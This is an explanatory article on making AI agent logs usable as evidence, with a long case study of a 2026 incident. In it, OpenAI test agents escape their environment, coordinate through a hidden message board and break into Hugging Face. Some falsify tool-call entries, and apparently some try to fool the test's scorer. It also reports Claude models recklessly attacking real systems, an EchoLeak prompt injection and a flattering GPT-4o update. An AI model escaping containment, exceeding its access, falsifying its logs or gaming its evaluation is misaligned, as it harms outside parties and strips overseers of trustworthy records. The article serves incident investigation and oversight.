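# AI system logs that third parties can read and verify

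## What does an AI system log contain, and who controls it?

A log is a time-ordered record that a computer system makes of its inputs, its outputs and what happens inside it. Operators of web servers, banks and telephone networks have kept logs for decades, mostly to find faults and trace intrusions. Systems built on large language models, which generate text, code or commands in response to text, also produce logs. When such a system causes harm, people can rarely tell why from the final output alone. A wrong payment looks the same whether the model misread the request, followed an instruction hidden in a web page or ran on a faulty update, and only a record of the intermediate steps can distinguish these cases.

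The developer is the company that builds the AI model or system and normally holds its logs. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as a travel agency whose customer-service assistant runs on another company's model. An investigator is anyone outside the developer who has to establish what happened, such as a regulator, court expert, evaluator or injured customer.

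### What one run leaves behind

A chatbot's log can be short, with just the user's message, the reply, the time and some account data. An agent produces far more log data. In an agent, a language model runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A tool is any program the model can call, such as a web search or a payment service.

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) describe this loop in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. It starts with an event, such as a user's message or a scheduled trigger. The software around the model, known as the scaffold, gathers the session history, stored memories about the user and descriptions of the available tools. It assembles them into a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's request. The model then writes its next step. If that step is a tool call, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to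 a list of messages and sends the list back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the loop reaches a step limit. The scaffold then picks out the messages to display. The full list typically holds the tool calls, their results and the intermediate reasoning as well as the visible replies, so a user's screenshot shows only part of it.

This message list is the core of a transcript, the part of a log that covers one run. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that a complete activity log covers the inputs and outputs of every component. Such a log includes web pages and documents that the system retrieved, the decisions of safety filters, error messages from tools, and metadata such as times, session identifiers and model versions. The servers around the AI system also keep ordinary records of sign-ins, network connections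 and file changes.

Few existing tools capture all of this. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging methods commonly retain inputs, outputs, timings and execution context. Fewer record the agent's reasoning or the permissions under which it acted. This is partly because a recorder can observe a tool call directly, but the system has to be built to expose its reasoning and link each action to an authorisation.

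### One record, field by field

Suppose a customer of the travel agency has a booking for two passengers at €420 each and asks to cancel one ticket. The agent refunds €840, the price of both tickets. This error is realistic. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists test runs in which agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. An invented record of the refund might look like this.

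| Field | Value | What it would let an investigator establish |
|---|---|---|
| session_id | s-4417 | Which conversation the event belongs to, and so which other records to request |
| event_id | evt_09 | The event's place in the sequence |
| time | 2026-11-12T14:03:27Z | When the refund happened, for comparison with the payment company's entry |
| model_requested | support-large | The model that the agency's software asked for |
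| model_used | support-large-20261109 | The exact version that answered, here three days old |
| system_prompt | refunds-v12 | Which standing instructions were in force |
| user_prompt | "Please cancel Anna's ticket" | What the customer asked for |
| documents | refund-policy, revision 5 | Which policy text the model had in front of it |
| reasoning | "Policy requires cancelling the whole booking" | The model's stated ground for the refund |
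| permission | refunds up to €1,000 | Whether the agent stayed within its authority |
| filter | refund check: passed | Whether a safeguard examined the action, and with what result |
| tool_call | issue_refund v2.1, booking K7Q2, €840 | The exact action and amount |
| tool_result | accepted, reference R-90311 | The tool's answer, with a reference to check elsewhere |

Several of these fields follow the session log for coding agents that Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose in *Agentic process evidence*. Their format has separate fields for the model the software requested and the model that ran, because a general model name can refer to different versions on different days. It requires the session identifier and each event's identifier, kind and time, but makes both model fields optional.

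An investigator learns most by reading the fields together. If revision 5 of the policy requires cancelling the whole booking, the agency's documents are at fault. If it does not, the model misread it. If the same prompts produced correct refunds until 9 November, the new version may be the cause. Ezell and his co-authors sort causes in roughly this way, into system factors (training, design, configuration), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information supplied) and cognitive errors (flaws in how the agent processed what it had). They suggest that user prompts and external information mainly help identify contextual factors, while reasoning traces, actions and metadata can help identify all three.

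The reasoning field needs the most care. It can reveal a false assumption or a plan to cheat before any action does. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve agents, recommends that operators save it for this reason. But Ezell and his co-authors note that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer, so readers need to check the sentence in the table against the policy document and the other fields.

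*Beyond Predictable Paths* treats the agent's input, meaning everything the model had available to process, as even more important. That input is hard to recover from a record like the one above, because "refunds-v12" and "revision 5" are only labels. The investigator also needs the texts those labels referred to on 12 November. Kirgis and colleagues describe the same difficulty in agent testing, where the instructions are split among the test, the scaffold and the model provider, and perhaps no one has all of them.

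### From event to reader

Six steps separate the refund from the person who reads about it: capture, storage, retention, selection, decoding and interpretation. The developer shapes the evidence by choosing what to record, what to keep, what to hand over and how others can read the result. A company can use any of these choices to slant the account of events without falsifying an entry. Deployers face the same choices for the logs they run themselves.

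What a log records depends heavily on default settings. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, an open specification for monitoring software that calls AI models, covers most of the items in the table, including opt-in fields for messages, retrieved documents, tool arguments and tool results. By default, the software should leave out instructions, inputs and outputs, because they are often sensitive and expensive to store. The log of the refund would then show that a model call took place, and perhaps the model's name and a count of tokens (the word fragments that models process), but nothing about Anna, the policy or the €840. Even when content recording is turned on, the specification lets operators filter or truncate messages.

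What a log contains also depends on where the recorder sits. Most of the methods that Wang and colleagues reviewed place it inside the agent's own software, where it has access to rich context but can record only what that software exposes. Others intercept traffic at an outer boundary. One system in the survey, AgentSight, monitors encrypted connections and the operating system from outside the application. Such a recorder can capture activity that the agent's software never reports, but an analyst must then work out which agent and task each event belonged to.

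OpenAI keeps the logs that it uses to detect abuse of its programming interface for up to 30 days by default, unless the law requires longer or the company needs them to protect its services or third parties. These logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of automated classifiers. OpenAI keeps stored conversations until the customer deletes them, and it keeps no abuse logs for audio transcription. Approved customers can choose "zero data retention", under which OpenAI does not keep their prompts or the model's responses once it has processed a request. Anthropic's policy was stricter in 2026, when it required 30 days' retention from business customers who wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic has since offered eligible customers a temporary zero-retention option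 for its Fable models, until they can move to a system in which monitoring data can stay in cloud storage that the customer controls.

Keeping logs for thirty days is enough for the double refund, which the agency's accountants would probably notice within a week or two, but it is short for harms that take longer to notice. An attacker can plant false memories in an agent a little at a time, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that even a six-month minimum may end before anyone recognises the compromise.

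**What is handed over.** Public reports of an AI incident can leave out the records needed to explain it. Ezell and his co-authors give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that researchers reported in 2025. A malicious email containing hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. The public advisories described the flaw but not why the model complied. To find that out, they write, investigators would need the email as the system ingested it, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning traces and the change logs for the defences. Because transcripts often hold personal data, they accept that a first incident report may contain a redacted log, provided that developers keep the fuller version for investigators who ask. In most cases, the company under investigation decides what to redact.

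A schema describes the fields in a record, the type of value each one takes and, ideally, what each one means. A parser is a program that uses a schema to split raw data into separate fields. Without the schema, an outsider who reads the entry "amt 84000" has to ask the developer whether it means €840, recorded in cents, or €84,000.

A common schema does not remove the problem entirely. Two systems may both have a field called "time", but one records when the model requested the refund and the other when the payment cleared. Wang and colleagues point out that uniform structure does not guarantee equal meaning. They also describe tools that use language models to interpret logs, such as Watson, which reconstructs an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs. The reconstruction may be useful, but it is an inference by a second system, and an investigator should be able to tell it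 apart from reasoning that the agent itself wrote.

Encryption can prevent a deployer from reading records it stores. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for business customers, the company does not expose its models' raw reasoning. Customers can ask for a summary, see how many tokens the reasoning used, and receive the reasoning in encrypted form to pass back with the next request. A deployer could therefore store the reasoning behind a disputed refund without being able to read it.

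### Accuracy, integrity and completeness

People often ask whether a log is "reliable", which runs together properties that can fail separately.

Accuracy at capture means that a record was true when the system wrote it. If the scaffold writes "accepted" as soon as it sends the refund request, and the payment company then declines it, the record is false from the start and careful storage only preserves the error. The risk is greater when an agent reports on its own conduct. Kainan and Hershman cite a review of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which investigators found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes one remedy, in which three independent interceptors record the agent's tool traffic, shell commands and file changes. After the session, a separate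 process compares this data with the agent's own account and scores how well they agree. The comparison can expose an invented command, but it cannot show whether the agent's stated reasons were the real ones, because no interceptor observes those.

Integrity means that a record has not changed since the system made it. If an employee alters €840 to €420 after the customer complains, the log has lost its integrity. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from data, helps to detect such changes because altering even one digit of the record produces a different hash. A digital signature links the data to a signer, who creates the signature with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. A timestamp records when something happened, normally by the recording machine's own clock, so it is reliable only if the clock is accurate and the people who can set it are trustworthy.

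None of these tools stops a developer who holds both the log and the keys from altering the record, computing a new hash and signing it again. An outsider who already has the earlier hash can detect the change. Hash chains and hash trees apply the same idea to logs with millions of entries.

Completeness means that no relevant record is missing. If evt_08 held a second message from the customer, "only Anna's, please keep mine", and the agency's copy jumped from evt_07 to evt_09, the log would be misleading even if every remaining record were true and unaltered. Here the skipped number reveals the gap, but no number would be skipped if the recorder had never captured the message, or if someone had renumbered the events before signing them. Kainan and Hershman say that a valid signature in their format establishes that a particular signer produced the data, but not that the contents are true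 or include every relevant fact.

### Who else holds a record

The developer is rarely the only party with evidence. The user has the visible conversation and knows things the developer may not, such as which accounts the agent could access, how the browser was set up and what other software was on the machine. The deployer can log every request it sends to the model and every response it receives, along with its own system prompt and policy documents. A cloud host can hold records of network connections, sign-ins and machines starting and stopping, but usually not the content of the messages.

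Tool providers' records are the most valuable check on what an agent did. In the refund case, the payment company has its own entry for R-90311, made by different software for a different purpose, and neither the agency nor the model's developer can edit it. If the agent's log has €420 and the payment company's has €840, the investigator knows to examine the discrepancy.

These outside records seldom contain the model's reasoning, and they expire on schedules that nobody coordinates. OpenAI notes that data sent to third-party tool servers falls under those servers' retention policies. It also deletes the contents of the temporary computers on which its models run code when each one expires, so files that an agent wrote there may be gone before anyone knows about an incident.

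Zero retention can also leave the evidence with the customer that deploys the system instead of the developer, which usually holds it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a scheme in which prompts and responses stay on infrastructure that the customer controls, and OpenAI receives only a limited signal about the type of risk that its automated checks detected. OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores the content, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. An investigator who asked OpenAI for a transcript would find either no copy or one that the company could not open, and would have to ask the customer, which may not want the record read.

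## What did the Hugging Face investigation show about AI logs as evidence?

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, agents running on those models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal server, and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside researchers each published an account. The accounts use different records of the same few days, so readers can compare what each kind of record can establish.

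### What Hugging Face could work out alone

When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, the company knew that an autonomous AI system had attacked it but not which model the system used. It could not tell whether the attacker had used a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or one that anybody can download.

Hugging Face's record of the attack itself was detailed. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the summary of a later timeline, in which Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. The agents had taken over a code sandbox belonging to another company's customer and used it as a base. Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from it while fighting the intrusion, then matched the logged commands to entries from their own servers. Without the sandbox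 logs, they would have seen only the part of the attack that touched their own machines.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model with freely downloadable weights, on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs to an outside provider. An investigator who plans to read logs with a developer's model may therefore need that developer's permission first.

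The two companies identified the attacker by comparing records. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, while following up a separate alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its own intrusion. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. Neither company could have edited the other's records, so the match was strong evidence that both were looking at the same event.

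### The terms for the outside researchers

OpenAI held the agents' written reasoning and let three outsiders read it: two staff members of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of their access. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

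OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what the agents did, in order
- how they reasoned about it
- whether they tried to conceal their actions
- whether they collaborated
- whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour (a question OpenAI asked to add)

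The agreement left out much that a regulator or an injured party would want to know. The researchers were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the quality of the company's own investigation. The scope also excluded the agents' earlier use of improvised message boards during training in May and their later compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The researchers' private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. They left out at least one relevant passage because they were too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it. Public readers can't see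 the original wording of the paraphrased passages, so they have to rely on the researchers' interpretation, which matters most where the original is ambiguous.

Wijk and colleagues could not run the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The team could read in the transcripts what an agent wrote before it joined the attack, but they could not rerun the agent to test whether it would have joined under different instructions or without messages from other agents.

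The investigation team also could not search OpenAI's systems itself, so it asked for data, and OpenAI's staff extracted it. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the team noticed no sign that it had. That is useful evidence that the transcripts are intact, although it comes from the company whose conduct they concern.

### How much of the record did they have?

The investigation began with about 80 transcripts, and OpenAI added about 200 more during the first visit. OpenAI's staff had picked them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of the vulnerabilities the agents used. That is a sensible way to find the break-in, but it could easily miss an agent that helped by organising others or passing on ideas without touching Hugging Face itself.

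The team used the message board to measure the gap in the transcripts. OpenAI's copy of the board, made on 20 July, held more than 70,000 messages and files. The researchers drew 100 messages at random, leaving out files, and searched the transcripts for the moment when an agent wrote each one. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could find the author of only three of those. OpenAI searched again and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced a quarter of them. Allowing for some missed matches, it estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

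By then the team had written two versions of its report. On 3 August it had sent OpenAI an optional request for broader data, offering to go ahead with the data it had if the report described the gaps. OpenAI chose to go ahead, saying that a complete set would take substantially longer to assemble. In the version they submitted on 7 August, the researchers warned that they could be missing important events. Five days later OpenAI shared its 30% estimate and invited them back to see a fuller collection.

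The new set held 1,196 transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. OpenAI had selected them with a plain text search for the board's location on the server, a rule simple enough for the researchers to evaluate themselves. When the team traced a fresh sample of 100 messages, it found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it. By the usual formula, a result of 93 out of 100 is compatible with a true figure of about 86% to 97%.

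After the second visit, the researchers still did not know how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. The fuller set of logs let them see who had written and read each message, so they could follow projects that involved dozens or hundreds of agents.

The test looked only for messages in the copy of the board, so it could miss others. Agents also communicated elsewhere, including through an outside file service and Hugging Face's own datasets. OpenAI estimated that the main board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages on that server, which the researchers found plausible but did not investigate closely. They saw no agent succeed in deleting or editing messages. However, agents had gained administrator rights over the machines running the server by 19 July, the day before OpenAI made its copy, and the researchers had no transcripts from that day.

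The researchers found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. These were all small tests and easy to recognise, but the researchers could not rule out subtler falsifications.

### Missing times and missing stretches

These transcripts gave only an approximate start and end time for each run, though a log is supposed to be time-ordered. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the times of individual actions with the time and computing power available. Without those times, nobody could tell which of two agents acted first, or whether a message came before or after the action it seemed to prompt.

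The researchers had to work out the times of the agents' actions from the contents of the logs. Some entries showed the time, for example when an agent ran a command that printed the date or received a dated reply from a website. The researchers estimated the times in between by assuming that each step took equally long. To check the method, they hid the known times one by one and predicted each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes of the true time. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

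These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy. Known times tend to cluster, so most trials tested the method where other known times were close by. The worst estimate was about nine hours off. In one case an event seemed to have happened before the message board existed, and the researchers concluded that either the transcript was out of order, their estimated time was wrong or they had misclassified the event. They would not have needed to estimate times if every action had been logged with a timestamp.

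Some activity was missing from the transcripts. The agents worked inside containers (isolated computing environments), which were sometimes reset to an earlier state. A reset erased the recent part of an agent's transcript and its memory of that period, but not the messages it had posted to the board. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from an erased period. The agent that wrote them later found them and reasoned that it could not remember sending them. An unknown share of the transcripts also broke off early.

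Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets caused the loss of 3–4% of the agents' activity after the agents found the board. Their first calculation gave 7.5%, which they thought was too high. OpenAI redacted their reasons for thinking so and their method for estimating how long each reset lasted. The lower figure has some support because it agrees with the message test, but outside readers cannot check why the estimate was lowered.

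### Who read the transcripts

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so the team gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. This was the other OpenAI model used in the attack, where it powered about 5% of the agents. The analysis agents searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, rated what they found and wrote well over a thousand pages of reports. The researchers spot-checked passages by hand. OpenAI supplied the computing for free. The researchers estimate that they used about $400,000 in API credits, or around $300 per transcript, a total few injured parties or court experts could pay.

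The analysis agents made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers did not notice the missing data for some time, and they expect other errors remain. They also ran out of time to read much of the output from several searches, including those on joint projects and on evading security checks.

Wijk and colleagues also worried about bias, because GPT-5.6 Sol often sided with the agent whose transcript it was reading. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, under an innocent-sounding label. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analysis agent to review the write-up, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, since other agents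 had approved the change. The researchers caught this case because they looked at it closely. They say they could not rule out deliberate deception by the model, and that they might not have detected it.

Reading by hand would have covered only a small fraction of the material, and the report would have missed most of the coordination it describes. However, the choice of model weakens the result. Hugging Face at least used a model from a different developer than the one whose agents had attacked it. Running two unrelated models over the same transcripts and comparing their answers would expose some of the errors and bias, if the developer allowed a competitor's model to read its data.

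### Where the accounts part ways

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day the outside researchers published theirs. OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the researchers' is 91, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI drew partly on the researchers' work, so the two reports are not fully independent sources. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

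| Account | Records it draws on | Best evidence for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Some logs from the hijacked sandbox and its own server records | Commands, their timing and the systems they reached | No access to the agents' reasoning |
| Wijk and colleagues | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board | How the agents coordinated and what reasons they gave | OpenAI supplied the data and set limits on scope and publication |
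| OpenAI | Internal records from May to July, including training runs | Events before and after the attack, and the company's response | The company is reporting on itself |

OpenAI's report covers important events that the outsiders were not allowed to examine. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to agents that were taking the same hacking test and using the server as a message board, and the on-call team decided that the test could continue. On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI took it offline, preserved its storage and resumed such tests on 7 July. OpenAI writes that leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board. The evidence was in the logs about two weeks before the break-in, and some employees had read it. OpenAI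 is the only source for these events. It deserves some credit for publishing facts that make it look slow, but outsiders cannot tell whether it left out others.

The accounts also differ on motive. Schneier on Security quotes Hugging Face's belief that the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI describes it similarly. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Many agents had already concluded that their own task was impossible, and if they were right, a stolen solution would not have helped them.

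Hugging Face could hardly have discovered this from its own records, since an agent looking for answers and one looking for scoring code may open the same files. The researchers' version fits the evidence better because it explains why agents with impossible tasks kept going. But it depends on written reasoning, which may not match the process that produced the behaviour, and on summaries by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had the same transcripts but described the motive differently, so people with access to the full record can still disagree about what it means.

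The accounts also conflict over the falsified entries. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors read a different record. An investigator would need to know which log each statement refers to and who can read it.

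### Was the investigation independent?

Critics said the investigation was not independent. OpenAI had chosen the dates, supplied the data and computing power, and could remove passages. It would also decide whether to invite METR back after the next incident. Some critics argued that no other industry would call such an arrangement independent, and that the law should force AI companies to admit investigators with full editorial control after a serious enough incident. Others objected that three people were too few, and that the team should have refused to take part when it learned how much was out of scope.

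The researchers concede part of this. They write that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies. They were aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. They took no payment apart from the free credits, and according to a statement at the front of their report, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions beyond the redactions they mark. They also praise OpenAI for sharing more data when they asked.

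Investigators rarely admit this kind of pressure, and the admission makes the report more credible on the points it does cover. Many of its findings are also embarrassing for OpenAI. But the critics are right about the structure, because the most important improvement in the evidence, from about 30% of the relevant activity to over 90%, happened because OpenAI decided to allow a third visit. As the technology newsletter Platformer pointed out, the company gave access voluntarily and did not have to publish this level of detail. A developer with more to hide could have stopped after the first visit, and the public would have received a report based on transcripts the developer had picked.

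METR had asked for more than this before the investigation began. In July it proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the worst in depth, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The aim would be to find out what drove an agent's behaviour and how its training and working conditions had produced that drive. Ideally, independent researchers would do the work or at least review it. Six of the seven questions OpenAI accepted resemble questions in that proposal, according to Wijk and colleagues. The agreement left out three others: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had led to the behaviour.

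Transcripts of one incident cannot answer these questions. The first requires transcripts from other tests and from ordinary use, the second a working copy of the model, and the third training records. OpenAI has moved the research model's files to restricted storage, so a later investigation could in principle still run the model if OpenAI agreed.

Anthropic, by contrast, assessed incidents involving its own models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

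The first conclusion counts against the company, which is a reason to believe it. The second is harder for outsiders to assess, because it depends on which transcripts Anthropic searched and how well the search worked. In the OpenAI case, the researchers' first search for deception missed the falsified entries. They found the entries only on the third visit, when they had more than four times as many transcripts.

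## What should be recorded before anything goes wrong?

Forensic readiness means preparing before an incident so that usable evidence will exist afterwards. Tan's *Forensic Readiness* (2001) gave it two objectives: to improve an organisation's ability to collect credible digital evidence, and to keep down the cost of forensic work after an incident. Collecting more data can provide better evidence but can also raise the cost, since someone has to store, protect and search it all. Collecting too little also adds work. The researchers in the Hugging Face case had to estimate when each agent acted because their transcripts lacked timestamps, which take only a few bytes per action to record.

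### Planning for evidence

Robert Rowlingson turned the idea into a procedure for businesses in *A Ten Step Process for Forensic Readiness* (2004). Suppose a hosting company tells an agent to delete test databases that nobody has used for 90 days, and at 02:10 one night the agent deletes a customer's live order database. A company that had followed Rowlingson's steps would already have done most of the work needed to investigate the deletion.

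1. Define the situations that call for evidence. "An agent destroys customer data" is on the list.
2. Identify the possible sources, such as the agent's transcript, the database server's log, the cloud host's sign-in records and the model developer's record of requests.
3. Decide which of these to collect, given their cost and likely use.
4. Set up a lawful and secure way to gather them.
5. Write a policy for storing and handling them. The company sends copies to an account that the agent's own password cannot open.
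6. Aim monitoring at the most serious incidents, for example with an alert when anyone deletes a database that had traffic that day.
7. Specify what triggers a formal investigation. Any loss of live customer data does.
8. Train staff. The night engineer knows to copy the agent's files before restarting it.
9. Document the case, with evidence for what happened and what damage it did.
10. Have lawyers review the case before the company acts on it.

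The international standard ISO/IEC 27037 (2012) covers identifying, collecting, copying and preserving digital evidence. Its criteria for evidence are that it be relevant, reliable and sufficient for a proper investigation. Even a perfectly preserved log is insufficient if it omits the databases that the agent read. A second standard, ISO/IEC 27043 (2015), describes an investigation from beginning to end. It includes readiness but makes it optional, because the organisation, not the investigator, decides whether to prepare.

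Rowlingson's procedure assumes that whoever collects the evidence will want to use it, which is a serious weakness when the organisation is an AI developer. The hosting company might want to use it, if it hopes to recover its losses from the developer. A developer that expects to be the defendant has less reason to put "our model ignored a clear instruction" on its list at step 1, and the later steps all depend on that list. Outsiders would need some say over which situations the developer prepares for.

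### What disappears first

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published two guides in 2006 that help with step 3. Its *Guide to Computer Security Log Management* describes the basic difficulty as balancing limited resources against a continuous supply of log data. Its *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* recommends ranking sources by their likely value, their volatility (how soon they will disappear) and the effort needed to obtain them. On a running computer, the guide suggests capturing network connections first, then login sessions and the contents of memory, because all three vanish when the machine shuts down.

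In the case of the deleted database, the agent's working files may disappear within minutes, when its container shuts down. Some of the transcript may be lost even earlier, while the agent is still working, because many scaffolds replace older messages with a summary when a session grows too long for the model to process. The original messages survive only if the scaffold saves them first. The database server may overwrite its log after some days. The model version remains available until the developer retires it, which could be months later but still before a lawsuit is underway.

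NIST's order assumes that an examiner reaches the machine while it is still running. Nobody will reach the agent's container at 02:10, so the software has to save data that would soon disappear as it creates it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes the scaffold, which handles everything the model receives, as the place where audit evidence is "produced or lost".

### A minimum set of records

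An investigator of the deletion would start with several possible explanations. The hosting company may have given the agent a wrong list. The scaffold may have cut off the column marked "live" before the model read the list. An attacker may have hidden an instruction in a database's description. The developer may have changed the model the day before, or somebody else may have used the agent's password. A record belongs in the minimum set if the investigator could not choose between two of these explanations without it.

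| Question | Records to keep | What an investigator could not settle without them |
|---|---|---|
| What was the agent told? | Full text of the system prompt, the request, stored memories, tool descriptions and messages from other agents, in the order the model received them | Whether the instruction was wrong or the model misread it |
| What did it see? | Every document and tool result exactly as it reached the model, and the original wherever the scaffold shortened it | Whether the model overlooked the word "live" or never received it |
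| What did it do? | Every tool call with its full arguments, the password or key it used, the response, and the state of the database before and after | Whether the agent or another user of the same password deleted the data |
| Which model acted? | Exact versions of the model and scaffold, their settings, and a dated list of changes to them | Whether an update caused the deletion |

Each record also needs a session identifier, its position in the sequence and a time. Times from different machines are comparable only if their clocks are synchronized. Under the UK Ministry of Justice's *Forensic readiness guide*, even security cameras and door locks should take their time from the same source as the computers.

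Developers could easily miss the difference between what a tool returned and what the model saw. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because the scaffold does not show it all the error messages. A log of only the tool's complete output would make the agent look careless. It is also a mistake to treat an instruction as a record of what the agent did. Many agents use "skills", written descriptions of how to do a kind of task. Pirch and colleagues point out that the model chooses the tool calls at run time, so one skill can lead to different actions in different contexts.

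When an agent keeps memories between sessions, the explanation for an action may be in a much older session. If the agent noted in August that the order database was "probably unused" and acted on the note in November, the explanation is in the August session. A company should therefore keep the record of how a memory arose for as long as the agent can use that memory, even if it deletes other transcripts from that month.

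The dated list of changes matters because a transcript can show a fault without showing its cause. Ezell and colleagues describe an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. Users' conversations could not have revealed the cause, which OpenAI thought might be a combination of several training changes that had each looked beneficial by itself.

The company should also record human decisions. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a record that links technical events to the people who owned, approved or waived them. For the deleted database, this record would show who gave the agent permission to delete live data and whether anyone had waived a check. Such entries would be few, but they might matter more to a court than anything the model wrote.

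### What recent proposals would add

In May 2026 an international meeting in Singapore produced guidance on managing the risks of AI agents, with contributors from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society. Under this guidance, those who build agents should log inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning. The record of reasoning should include plans that the agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Deployers should protect the logs against tampering and set up alerts. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them is responsible for keeping their records coherent.

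Most of this matches the table, but no recorder can directly observe a document's influence on the model. A log can show that the database's description reached the model just before the deletion, and perhaps that the model mentioned it. Finding out whether the model would have deleted the database anyway requires an experiment. *AgentTrace* (2026) proposes a common structure for "cognitive", operational and contextual records. It has the same problem, because it requires records to be faithful to an agent's internal as well as external behaviour.

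Links between records are easier to supply. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a sample log entry that connects each tool call to its session, to a step in the agent's plan and to the permission that allowed it. An investigator could then find which deletions used a particular permission after the plan changed. The entry also records the version of the policy that authorised the call and a hash of the context behind that decision. An investigator can use the hash to confirm that a document is the one the policy check used, but only if somebody kept the document.

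Such links might have helped with Who&When, a benchmark of logs from teams of agents that failed. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the best of three early methods found the step responsible for the failure in only 14.2% of cases. Newer models may well do better, but they would still have to guess at connections missing from the logs. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, found that few existing schemas cover reasoning, retrieval, tool calls, memory, messages between agents and changes to outside systems together; the deletion involves nearly all of them.

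### Running the model again

An investigator might hope to settle the matter by giving the same model the same input and watching what it does. The second run may differ from the first, partly because language models normally choose their words at random. The model computes a score z for each possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

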